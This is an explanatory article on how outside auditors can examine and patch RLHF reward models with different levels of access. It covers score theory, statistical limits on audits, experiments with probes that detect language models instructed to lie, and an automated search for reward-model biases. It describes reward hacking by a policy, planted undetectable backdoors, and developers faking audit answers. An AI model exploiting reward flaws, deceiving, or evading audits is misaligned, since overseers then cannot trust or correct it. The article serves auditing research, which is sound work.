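# Auditing and patching a reward model from outside, with and without its training data

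## What a reward model is and what an outside auditor may be given

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to responses to a prompt. The scores predict which response people, or AI judges standing in for people, would prefer. Companies that build chatbots use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model that already writes fluent text learns which answers to favour. Researchers call this language model the policy. Users never see the scores, but the scores affect what users read because training pushes the policy toward whatever scores well. If a reward model gives longer answers higher scores regardless of their content, for example, the policy can raise its scores by padding its answers. Researchers call this kind of exploitation reward hacking.

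So people outside the company have a reason to examine the reward model itself, not only the chatbot. How much they can learn depends on how the reward model works and which parts of it they can access.

### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is trained on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair with a label marking the preferred response. The label may come from a paid annotator, a member of the public or another language model. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses 155,577 human-labelled comparisons from Arena, a site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, and then makes a synthetic version of the dataset by replacing each human label with one from a language model.

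Turning choices into scores takes a formula, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, treats it as the canonical starting point. Each response gets a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

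Equal scores give each response a 50% probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded choice. If the preferred response scores 2 higher than the other, the loss is about 0.13; if it scores 2 lower, the loss is about 2.13, so confident mistakes have the largest effect on the parameters.

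The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the scores for each prompt can also shift by their own constant, because preference pairs only compare responses to the same prompt. An auditor can therefore safely compare scores only between responses to the same prompt. The auditor learns nothing from a score of 7 by itself, and little more from comparing a 7 on a medical question with a 4 on a poem.

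To build the scorer, a developer usually takes an existing language model, removes the layer that predicts the next word and puts a reward head in its place. The language model reads the prompt and the response together. At the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one) its final layer holds a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, which summarises what it has read. The reward head turns this list into one number:

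r = w · h + b

Here w is a list of learned weights as long as h. The head multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w, adds up the products and then adds a constant b, which cancels out when two scores are compared. The score rises when the hidden state moves in the direction of w and stays the same when it moves at right angles to w.

That last step is simple enough to read off the weights. The hard part is h, which is computed by billions of parameters, most of them shaped long before anyone collected a preference pair. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes an extreme case, a model from the GRM family whose developers trained only the linear head and left the underlying Llama 3 language model unchanged. That reward model relies entirely on features Llama 3 already had. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines ten open reward models and traces some of their biases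 to the pretrained language models they were built on. So even the complete preference data would leave part of a reward model's behaviour unexplained.

### How the score steers a chatbot

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N: sample N responses and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy's own parameters. It looks for the policy π that maximises

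E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt and y is a response that the policy generates. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for straying from a reference model, π_ref, which is normally the policy as it stood before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved away from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. Without the penalty the policy tends to drift toward text that scores well and reads badly.

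This objective has an exact solution, which Lamparth and colleagues use throughout their analysis:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

If the reference model would produce two responses equally often and one scores 2 points more than the other, the ideal policy produces the higher-scoring one about 7.4 times as often when β is 1, and about 55 times as often when β is 0.5. Real training only approximates this. A constant added to all the scores for one prompt cancels out, as it does in Bradley-Terry, but doubling every score widens the gaps and has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different chatbots, as Lamparth and colleagues note, and an auditor who sees only rankings would miss the difference.

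### Other graders

Many developers now use a language model as a judge, as an alternative to a scorer with a linear head. The judge reads written grading instructions, compares the responses in words and then gives a verdict. Developers call a model trained for this job a generative reward model. *RightDiff* (2026) builds its training examples by having a large language model list the differences between two responses, write a rubric with the responses hidden, judge the responses criterion by criterion, and then choose the better one.

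Rule-based checkers are cruder, but their results are harder to dispute. They compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run code against tests. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences. *RRC* (2026) therefore tests its learned graders on open-ended chat, where no rule can supply the reward.

Much of what an auditor can do to a linear-head model carries over to these graders, though not all of it:

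| Grader | Testing by queries | Inspecting weights | Reading preference data | What a patch can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with a linear head | Yes | Yes, including the head | Yes | Scores or weights |
| Language model as judge | Yes | Yes if the weights are open, but there is usually no reward head | Only if the developer trained the judge on such data | Scores, weights or grading instructions |
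| Rule-based checker | Yes, though reading the code is quicker | Nothing to inspect | None exists; the reference answers and tests take its place | The rule |

Lambert also describes graders for reasoning tasks that score every step or every token of a solution. Many of these keep a linear layer on top, so an auditor can inspect them in the same way, but each response has many scores instead of one. Lamparth and colleagues say their framework for checking whether a patch worked applies to any grader that outputs a number, including generative, rubric-scored and rule-based ones.

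### Where reward models are

Many developers publish the weights of their reward models, so hundreds of people have downloaded, tested and taken apart these models. By mid-2025 RewardBench, the first public benchmark for reward models, listed 166 of them, most with open weights, according to Liu and colleagues. Their company, Skywork AI, published eight that year, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The GRM family includes models of 2, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the Allen Institute for AI (Allen AI) released a set built on Llama 3.1 alongside a second version of the benchmark. But Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had highly similar training data, so a flaw in one may well turn up in others.

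A developer can release a reward model's weights without releasing its training data. Skywork trained its eight models on 26 million preference pairs selected from a collection of 40 million. A reader asked on the Hugging Face page for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) whether the company would release the collection, and had received no reply there as of May 2026. The InternLM2 reward models were trained on 2.4 million pairs that are not public. Some training data is open, such as the more than 40,000 human-annotated samples released with *HelpSteer3-Preference* under a licence that lets anyone reuse them.

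A provider can also offer a reward model as a scoring service that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number or a verdict, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Researchers already use commercial language models this way by prompting them to act as judges. Liu and colleagues list GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same results table as the open reward models.

The reward models behind most commercial chatbots are in neither group and stay inside the company. In a 2023 Interconnects newsletter post, *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, Lambert described the reward model as the only piece of the RLHF pipeline that researchers had never had substantive access to, and asked OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading developer to let researchers query one. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, report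 that AI companies are becoming more restrictive about their data, architectures and other components.

### What an auditor may get, and who the auditors are

Four situations cover most of what an outsider meets:

- The chatbot only. The auditor can talk to the policy but never sees a score.
- Query access. The auditor can send prompts and responses to the reward model and see scores or rankings, and nothing else.
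- Weight access. The auditor can run the reward model, read its internal activations and gradients, and change its parameters.
- Data access. The auditor can read the preference data and the records of how the developer collected and used them.

Weight access includes everything that query access offers. Data access is separate, and an auditor may have it with or without the weights. The wider literature on AI audits has other names for much the same divisions. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access (queries), white-box access (weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune) and outside-the-box access (documentation, code, training data and the like). They also describe an arrangement between black-box and white-box access, in which auditors can run any computation on a system but cannot copy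 its parameters. These terms need care here, because "black-box access" to a chatbot gives no direct access to the reward model used to train it.

Even a well-placed auditor normally works without the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically covers the weights, the training procedure and the source code, but not the data.

Vadlamani and colleagues sort auditors of AI systems in general by the access they usually get. Academic researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users mostly get query access. Contracted evaluators get limited internal information under controlled conditions, and regulators get that or more, depending on their legal powers. This order only partly holds for reward models. Academics have full access to the weights of any open reward model but usually none to those of a closed one, so their audits concentrate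 on open models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) could study only open models that ran on local computers, and most of its results date from about a year before it appeared.

Companies and researchers who download an open reward model to train their own product are also outsiders, though they get less attention. The model's flaws can affect their product, and they can change their copy however they like, but they lack a reliable way to choose a model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that the best reward model for RLHF depends on the user's own training setup, so a high leaderboard rank is not enough to choose by.

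### Finding a flaw and changing the scores

Auditing a reward model means finding a flaw in it and measuring that flaw. Patching means changing the scores, the weights or the grading instructions to remove the flaw without rebuilding the model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) does both. It measures how much features such as length and expressions of uncertainty sway five open reward models, then edits the hidden state just before it reaches the reward head, which corrects some of the scores without retraining.

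Auditing and patching can require different access. A regulator who wants to know whether a flaw exists may need only queries. Some patches also need only queries. In one experiment, Lamparth and colleagues subtract a fixed amount from the score for every hundred tokens in the response, which anyone who can see the score can do. But the subtraction affects a chatbot only if whoever trains or runs it uses the corrected score. An outsider who patches a downloaded copy of the reward model doesn't change the developer's product.

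### Why the training data are missing

Competition is the reason most often given for restricting access. Vadlamani and colleagues link companies' growing secrecy to competition, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* warns that overly broad audit access can undermine a company's competitive advantage. Preference data are probably worth guarding. When Liu and colleagues compared ways of cleaning theirs, filtering by language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points on their benchmark average, and human checking improved it by 2.3. A rival who obtained the finished data would benefit from that work without having to do it. Competition is a weaker reason to refuse query access to the model. In 2023 Interconnects guessed that companies feared imitation, but also argued that reward models seemed to carry less intellectual-property risk than the language models whose outputs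 people were already training on.

Privacy is another reason. Prompts from real users can contain names, illnesses and addresses, and the collection records can link an annotator to thousands of individual judgements, some of them on moral or political questions. The risk varies widely. Liu and colleagues scanned their 40 million pairs for personal information and flagged about 28,000, or 0.07%, and most of the more sensitive cases held only indirect identifiers such as age or gender. But more than 99% of that collection contains machine-written text, and a company's logs of real conversations would probably hold more personal information.

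Licences also affect what a developer can show an auditor. The Skywork collection draws on more than 40 public sources, all with terms that allow redistribution, and the company keeps files that record the terms and attribution for each. A developer who bought labels from a contractor, or mixed in data licensed for internal use, may have no right to show that data to anyone else.

Sometimes the developer cannot produce the data at all, because the company has closed, staff have left or storage has been wiped. The surviving data may also differ from what the model was trained on. Skywork's data went through eight rounds of relabelling and then a large automatic filter, and for one model the team swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels on pairs it had earlier discarded. Without a record of those steps, the original files would mislead an auditor. When one team builds its reward model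 on another team's, each holds only the data from its own stage. *AdaJudge* reports that a model called URM was built on one of Skywork's first-generation models, whose 80,000 training pairs happened to be public.

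## What each kind of access can and cannot prove

Some claims about a reward model require much more access than others. An auditor needs only two responses and their scores to show that the model scored a false answer above a true one. Showing that it never does so requires far more. Attributing the error to annotators who liked confident writing also requires the preference data. An auditor who writes down the claim first can check whether the available access could support it.

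### What the data leave open

Even an auditor with both the weights and the complete preference data cannot settle some questions, such as the absolute level of the scores, which the preference pairs determine only up to a constant for each prompt. So *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on pairs kept out of training, its calibration (whether responses with a predicted 70% chance of winning win about 70% of the time) and the behaviour of the chatbot it trains.

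A bigger problem is that very different reward functions can fit the same pairs. Suppose the preferred response in every pair is accurate and 100 tokens longer than the other, which contains an error. A reward function that gives one point for accuracy and another that gives only a point for every 100 tokens both produce a gap of 1 on every pair. They therefore have the same loss, and more data of the same kind would never distinguish them. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that in preference data a spurious feature can look exactly like one that matters.

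Queries can distinguish a reward function that favors accuracy from one that favors length. The auditor writes a short accurate response and a long wrong one, and sees which scores higher. This shows which function the reward model learned, but not what the annotators wanted, since they only saw accuracy and length together. With access to the data instead, the auditor can see the annotators' choices but can't tell from them which of the possible reward functions the model learned.

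According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the scores of two responses, or of two features of responses, are comparable only if similar comparisons in the training data connect them. If annotators compared polite answers with rude ones, and correct code with broken code, but never had to choose between politeness and correctness, the model's scores will still imply a relative weight for the two, even though no annotator's choices support it.

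*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with unlimited data, for agents that act step by step and judges who compare two stretches of behaviour. Judges who make mistakes can reveal more than judges who don't. If the mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the judge sees each pair many times, the share of votes gives the size of the gap between the two scores. For example, 73% for A means that A scores 1 higher. A judge who never errs picks A every time, whether the gap is 0.1 or 10, and so reveals only the order. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the mistakes, and real people's mistakes may take another form. Similarly, if a language model acting as judge always returns the same verdict on a pair,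 an auditor who queries it learns only the order.

Skalse and colleagues consider ambiguity harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in use. The constant for each prompt is harmless by this standard, but the confusion between length and accuracy is not, because a policy in training can produce long wrong answers that the dataset never contained. They also note that if an agent can reach situations very different from those in the data, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

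Pooled votes can also hide disagreement between people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when annotators have different preferences, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of preferences, which requires rankings of three or more responses. For example, an even split between a blunt answer and a gentle one could mean that all the annotators are indifferent, or that half prefer each answer. If they ranked those two answers and a middling one, the two groups would produce two orders, while indifferent annotators would produce all six. An auditor with only pairs and labels could mistake the disagreement for noise. Records that link each label to an annotator might help.

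### Same ranking, different chatbot

Training depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as on how the scores rank responses. Suppose the reference model writes two responses equally often, their scores differ by 1, and the penalty strength β is 1. The ideal policy then produces the higher-scoring response e¹/(e¹ + 1) of the time, or 73%. Tripling every score raises that share to e³/(e³ + 1), or 95%. The ranking stays the same, so both reward models would get the same result on a benchmark that counts correctly ordered pairs.

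If the developer triples β as well, the share goes back to 73%, and *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows that any common positive factor cancels in the same way. An auditor who reports that a reward model adds half a point for flattery has therefore said little about the chatbot, because half a point multiplies the odds of the flattering response by about 1.6 when β is 1 and by about 148 when β is 0.1.

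Many developers rescale the scores before training, which removes simple differences of this kind. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes this as common practice and does it in its own experiments. The paper uses variance to measure how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the responses a policy is likely to write. Tripling the scores multiplies the variance by nine, from 0.25 to 2.25 in the two-response example, and dividing the scores by their standard deviation cancels the change.

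Rescaling can't correct uneven gaps between scores. Suppose one reward model gives three equally likely responses scores of 0, 1 and 2, and another gives them 0, 0.1 and 2. With β at 1, the middle response appears 24% of the time under the first model and 12% under the second. An auditor who sees numerical scores can compare these gaps and report a bias as a fraction of the usual spread between responses, which is more informative than raw points. But to predict the effect on the chatbot, the auditor also needs β and the details of any rescaling, which only the developer has.

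### Showing a flaw and ruling one out

An auditor can prove that a flaw exists by finding one bad pair, but can't rule the flaw out however many good pairs they find, because the next one might fail. Casper and colleagues state the general principle that, without additional assumptions, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a system the auditor can only query.

Suppose the auditor draws test cases independently and at random from a stated audit distribution, and can recognise any failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of N clean results in a row is (1 − p)^N. For 3,000 queries and a rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 5%. So after 3,000 queries with no failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million responses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three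 million clean queries.

The bound covers only the distribution that the queries came from, and training moves the policy away from it. Imagine that one response in 10,000 contains a phrase to which the reward model mistakenly gives 10 extra points, and that all other responses score alike. A random sample of 3,000 would miss the phrase 74% of the time. With β at 1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of such a response by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the phrase appears in 69% of its answers. Real training might never stumble on so rare a phrase, but the clean sample gives no assurance of that. (The same shift underlies a proof by Lamparth and colleagues that scores on the audit distribution cannot certify a patch.)

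An auditor who uses each result to choose the next query is more likely to catch a violation, as Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. But the simple bound no longer applies to queries chosen that way, so an auditor who also wants a failure rate should keep a separate random sample for it.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from a presumption and checks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. If the auditor presumes that the system complies, the audit can show a violation but can never provide statistically significant confirmation of compliance. Their example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules require enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but don't specify the presumption. If the presumption is compliance, a fair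 tool can never meet that standard, and employers have a reason to hand over as little data as possible. Presuming a violation instead puts the burden of proof on the company.

In this reversed kind of test, an auditor can use the 3,000 clean queries to reject the presumption that the failure rate is 0.1% or more, but no number of queries can rule out a rate above zero.

The wording of a requirement matters as much as the presumption. An auditor can estimate an average, such as the extra score for 100 more tokens, from a sample. But Cen and Alur also discuss requirements on a maximum, such as keeping the worst harm over a whole set of inputs under a limit. A random sample can refute a claim that a model meets such a requirement but can't establish it. Testing many properties also raises the risk of a false alarm. If an auditor tests 20 independent properties of a sound model, each with a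 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant a flaw in a classifier that no feasible amount of querying will find. For certain simple kinds of network, and under further assumptions about computational hardness, even the full weights and training data do not help. These results concern deliberate sabotage, whereas a reward model's bias toward long answers usually arises by accident, and ordinary tests can find it.

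### The dispute over query access

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to try, so auditors guess which ones matter and tend to miss strange failures. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which change to an input would push the output in a given direction. Several query-only attacks estimate the same gradients, but they need many queries to do it.

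They also point out that an auditor who can only query a system cannot study its parts separately. For example, a scoring service might subtract a length penalty from the reward head's output, and an auditor who saw only the final score could wrongly conclude that the reward model had no length bias. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the outputs for those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

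Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot will flatter users by slanting its answers to suit those who mention being conservative or liberal. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples in which the slant does not appear. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a classifier to detect the user's politics in them. If no classifier succeeds, that is stronger evidence that the model cannot slant its answers on this basis, but it is not proof, since a better classifier might succeed. Casper and colleagues described these methods as imperfect and thorough analysis of large networks as an open challenge.

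Cen and Alur conclude that an auditor needs at least query access, because only the trained model shows how it behaves. The training data, the training procedure, and the architecture without its weights each offer suggestive evidence at best, since developers can build many different models from any one of them, depending on their other choices.

They also see practical advantages in it. Queries reveal no code or data. An auditor can run them before release, on situations that have not yet come up, and can reuse a test when the developer changes the architecture. Repeating a query takes little effort, whereas an audit of human hiring managers takes much of their time and lets them misreport their preferences.

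Cen and Alur accept that an auditor cannot learn from queries what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They describe a case similar to a reward model, in which one of the formulas that ranked posts in Facebook's News Feed around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which amplified emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify that weight or drop it.

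The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues want deeper access wherever the stakes call for more scrutiny. Cen and Alur agree that queries are not enough for every audit, though they think full access to the whole development process is often unnecessary. They disagree most about how far to trust query results. Cen and Alur write that these results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor is querying the system actually in use, and they list protection against manipulation among the unsolved problems.

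Their argument also needs adjusting for reward models, because the deployed system is the chatbot. A test of it can show that the chatbot flatters people. It can't show that the reward model is to blame, because the habit may come from pretraining or from another stage. Which access is enough therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | Least access that can support it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
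| The chatbot has this flaw | The chatbot only | Whether the reward model caused it |
| The reward model prefers this bad response to that good one | Query access, rankings suffice | How often it happens, and why |
| The failure rate is below a stated limit | Query access with random draws | Every other distribution |
| The bias will change the chatbot by a given amount | Query access with numerical scores, plus β and any rescaling | How far real training departs from the ideal |
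| The score depends on a particular internal feature | Weight access | Whether the preference data taught it |
| The labels favour the flaw | Data access | Whether the reward model learned it |
| No input triggers the flaw | None, in general | |

### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access is worth compared with an auditor's other resources. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to take in whatever the auditor can see and give the audit's answer. They varied the level of access, the number of queries, and the number of parameters in the probe, which stood for computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's output. Higher levels added the raw score or word probabilities behind the output, then the hidden layers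 one at a time, starting nearest the output. They ran each combination 64 times with different random seeds. Where two combinations gave equally good audits, one resource could replace another.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, with gaps of varying size, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. Larger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least about 10,000 parameters. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, predictions alone were enough for an accurate estimate, so queries and computing power almost completely replaced greater access. This makes sense because the gap is calculated entirely from the classifier's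 outputs.

The second task was to detect when a developer cheated by returning the classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor asked about. Goyal and colleagues chose substitutes that were close to the original input and had the opposite prediction and a similar level of confidence. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

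With predictions alone, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however many queries or parameters it had. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05, bringing the average to only about 0.69. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100 per classifier, and probe size rarely mattered.

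The auditor's chance of catching substituted inputs depends on how carefully the developer chooses them. In a variant, Goyal and colleagues chose the nearest input with the opposite prediction, without matching the confidence. The substitutes then had scores close to zero, and a probe with the raw scores caught nearly all of them. A more determined developer could also fake the hidden layers, though producing a consistent set of layers is harder than flipping one output. With a remote scoring service, an auditor who sees only verdicts may be unable to check that the verdicts belong to the responses submitted.

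The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and transcripts in which a system prompt instructed the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise answer. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the system prompt. On average, the first hidden layer raised AUROC by 0.13, and each later layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

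More transcripts helped most when the probe had no hidden layers. Going from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without them and about 0.06 with them. On average, 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer (0.90) did slightly worse than 100 transcripts with one (0.92). But the average conceals large differences between models, as these results for the largest probe show:

| Language model | 3,000 transcripts, text and word probabilities | 100 transcripts, plus one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, plus one hidden layer |
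|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

Having thirty times as many transcripts made up for the missing layer in Mistral and Gemma, but was far from enough in Qwen. A regulator who based an access rule on tests of Gemma would therefore get it wrong for Qwen.

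The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lie they had not trained on. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on the new ones. In one new kind, the model picked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question because the user had stated a harmful purpose. On these lies, the Llama and Mistral probes did no better than guessing, and using hidden layers gave worse detection than using word probabilities alone. Training on more transcripts of the familiar kind also lowered average performance on the new kinds for every probe that used hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes overfitted to the kind of lie they were trained on. An auditor who trains a detector on known flaws runs the same risk with unknown ones.

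These results support part of each side's case. Queries were enough to estimate an average over outputs, but useless against a careful cheat who revealed only predictions. The experiment does not test the strongest argument for deeper access, because its probes used hidden layers but not gradients, fine-tuning or the model's training data. The probes were also trained on labelled examples, which an auditor may not have, and a better method might achieve more with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with weights and training data found a language model's hidden objective and a team with only API access did not.

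None of their targets was a reward model, so applying the numbers to one is guesswork. The fairness result probably applies best to reward models, because a reward model's average preference for length is also a difference between outputs. An auditor with enough queries should be able to measure it without seeing the weights.

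## Finding biases by querying the reward model

An auditor with query access can measure a reward model's preference for an attribute by adding that attribute to responses and seeing how the scores change. The basic tool is the counterfactual pair, two versions of a response that differ, as far as possible, in one attribute only. A full test takes six steps:

1. Choose the prompts and collect ordinary responses to them.
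2. Write a second version of each response that adds or removes the attribute and leaves the rest alone.
3. Score both versions and average the differences.
4. Ask people, or an AI judge, which version in each pair is better.
5. If several attributes are under test, demand stronger evidence for each one.
6. Measure whatever survives again on fresh prompts.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why it can be misleading to compare existing responses that have the attribute with others that lack it, instead of rewriting them. If the negative responses in a sample also contain more typos, a reward model that penalises only typos will seem to penalise negativity, and a larger sample won't correct this.

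The fourth step is to separate biases from legitimate preferences. A reward model should score correct answers higher, so a score difference is a bias only if people don't want the attribute rewarded.

### How many pairs to write

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for comparing two language models on the same questions. It works equally well for two versions of the same response:

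n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² · σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score differences across pairs, and δ is the smallest average difference the auditor wants to detect. The two z values, from the normal distribution, are 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power).

If the standard deviation is 2 and the true difference is 0.4, n is 2.80² × 4 / 0.16, or about 200 pairs. If the auditor tests 20 candidate attributes, the usual safeguard is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% risk by the number of tests. Each candidate then has to pass at 0.25%, which raises the first z value to 3.02 and the requirement to about 370 pairs per candidate. If all 20 candidates share the same original responses, the auditor needs 370 originals and 7,400 rewrites.

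A standard deviation of 2 is realistic. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) tested one attribute on 20 topics with 240 cases each, and its confidence intervals imply standard deviations from about 1.7 to 3.5, depending on the topic. At 3.5, the auditor in the example would need about 600 pairs instead of 200.

The formula assumes independent pairs, but pairs that share a prompt are not independent. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark, which would take nine times as much data to offset. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases. Rewrites of the same response likewise need to be resampled together. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between the score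 differences from any two of their rewriting models, so three rewrites of each of 100 responses provide roughly as much information as 150 independent pairs.

### When only rankings come back

If a service reports only which response ranks higher, the auditor can count how often the version with the attribute wins and compare that share with 50%. In the example above, if the differences follow a normal distribution, the version with the attribute wins 58% of the time. Detecting this takes about 310 pairs instead of 200, or about 590 with 20 candidates. When the grader is a language model that reads both responses together, the auditor should submit every pair in both orders, because some graders favour the first or last response.

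When an auditor sees only rankings, losing the size of the score differences matters more than needing extra queries. Suppose an attribute lowers the score by 0.1 in 90% of pairs and raises it by 5 in the other 10%. The average effect is +0.41, but the version with the attribute ranks higher in only 10% of pairs. The auditor would report that the reward model penalises the attribute, while training could push the policy strongly toward it on the prompts where it gains 5 points.

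### An automated search

Wang and colleagues automated nearly the whole procedure, including the choice of attributes to test. An attribute, for them, is a feature described in ordinary language that a text either has or lacks. They measure two numbers for each attribute A:

- R(A) is the average score of the versions with A minus the average score of the versions without it.
- J(A) is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with A, with a tie counting as half.

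A is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5.

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics by hand, from Python debugging to the interpretation of dreams, and had language models write prompts for each. Six open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model then read several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and proposed features that set them apart. To steer this model toward features people might dislike, they reversed the scores it saw and asked for features of the answers shown with low scores.

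The search then starts with 64 candidate attributes for each topic. In each round, a rewriting model adds each candidate to a batch of answers, the reward model and the judge compare the versions, and the program keeps the candidates that best combine a high R with a low J. A language model then writes four variations on each one kept for the next round. After five rounds and about 320 candidates, at most ten remain for each topic.

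Up to this point, GPT-5 mini did all the rewriting. For validation on fresh prompts, Wang and colleagues added Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast as rewriters, reasoning that an effect seen with several rewriters is more likely to come from the attribute itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge throughout. The researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, then removed duplicates and harmless attributes by hand.

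Their target was Skywork-V2-8B, one of the eight Skywork models and the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2 at the time. The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. Ten of them passed a final test on unseen prompts, which required a significant effect on both the reward model and the judge with at least two of the three rewriters. The table shows six of the 17, with results for GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku and Grok in that order.

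| Attribute | Topic | Score difference | Judge win rate | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | Yes |
| Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 | Yes |
| Suggests a mental health professional if the topic causes distress | Conspiracy theories | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 | Yes |
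| Encourages the user to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | 1.73, 2.08, −0.17 | 0.32, 0.55, 0.11 | Yes |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | No |
| Long bullets instead of short, punchy lines | TikTok ideas | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | No |

Adding "Hope this helps!" reliably raises the score by almost a point, but the judge showed no preference either way, so it doesn't count as a bias under the definition. The long bullets show why one rewriter is not enough, since GPT-5 mini's versions gained more than 6 points and Claude Haiku's gained almost nothing. GPT-5 mini's rewrites produced the largest score difference for 12 of the 17 candidates, which would be expected if the search had partly selected attributes that suited how that model writes them.

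Some of the ten biases may not be flaws. The judge chose against the suggestion to see a mental health professional in about four out of five pairs, but a company might well want its chatbot to make that suggestion. An auditor should read the pairs before reporting a bias.

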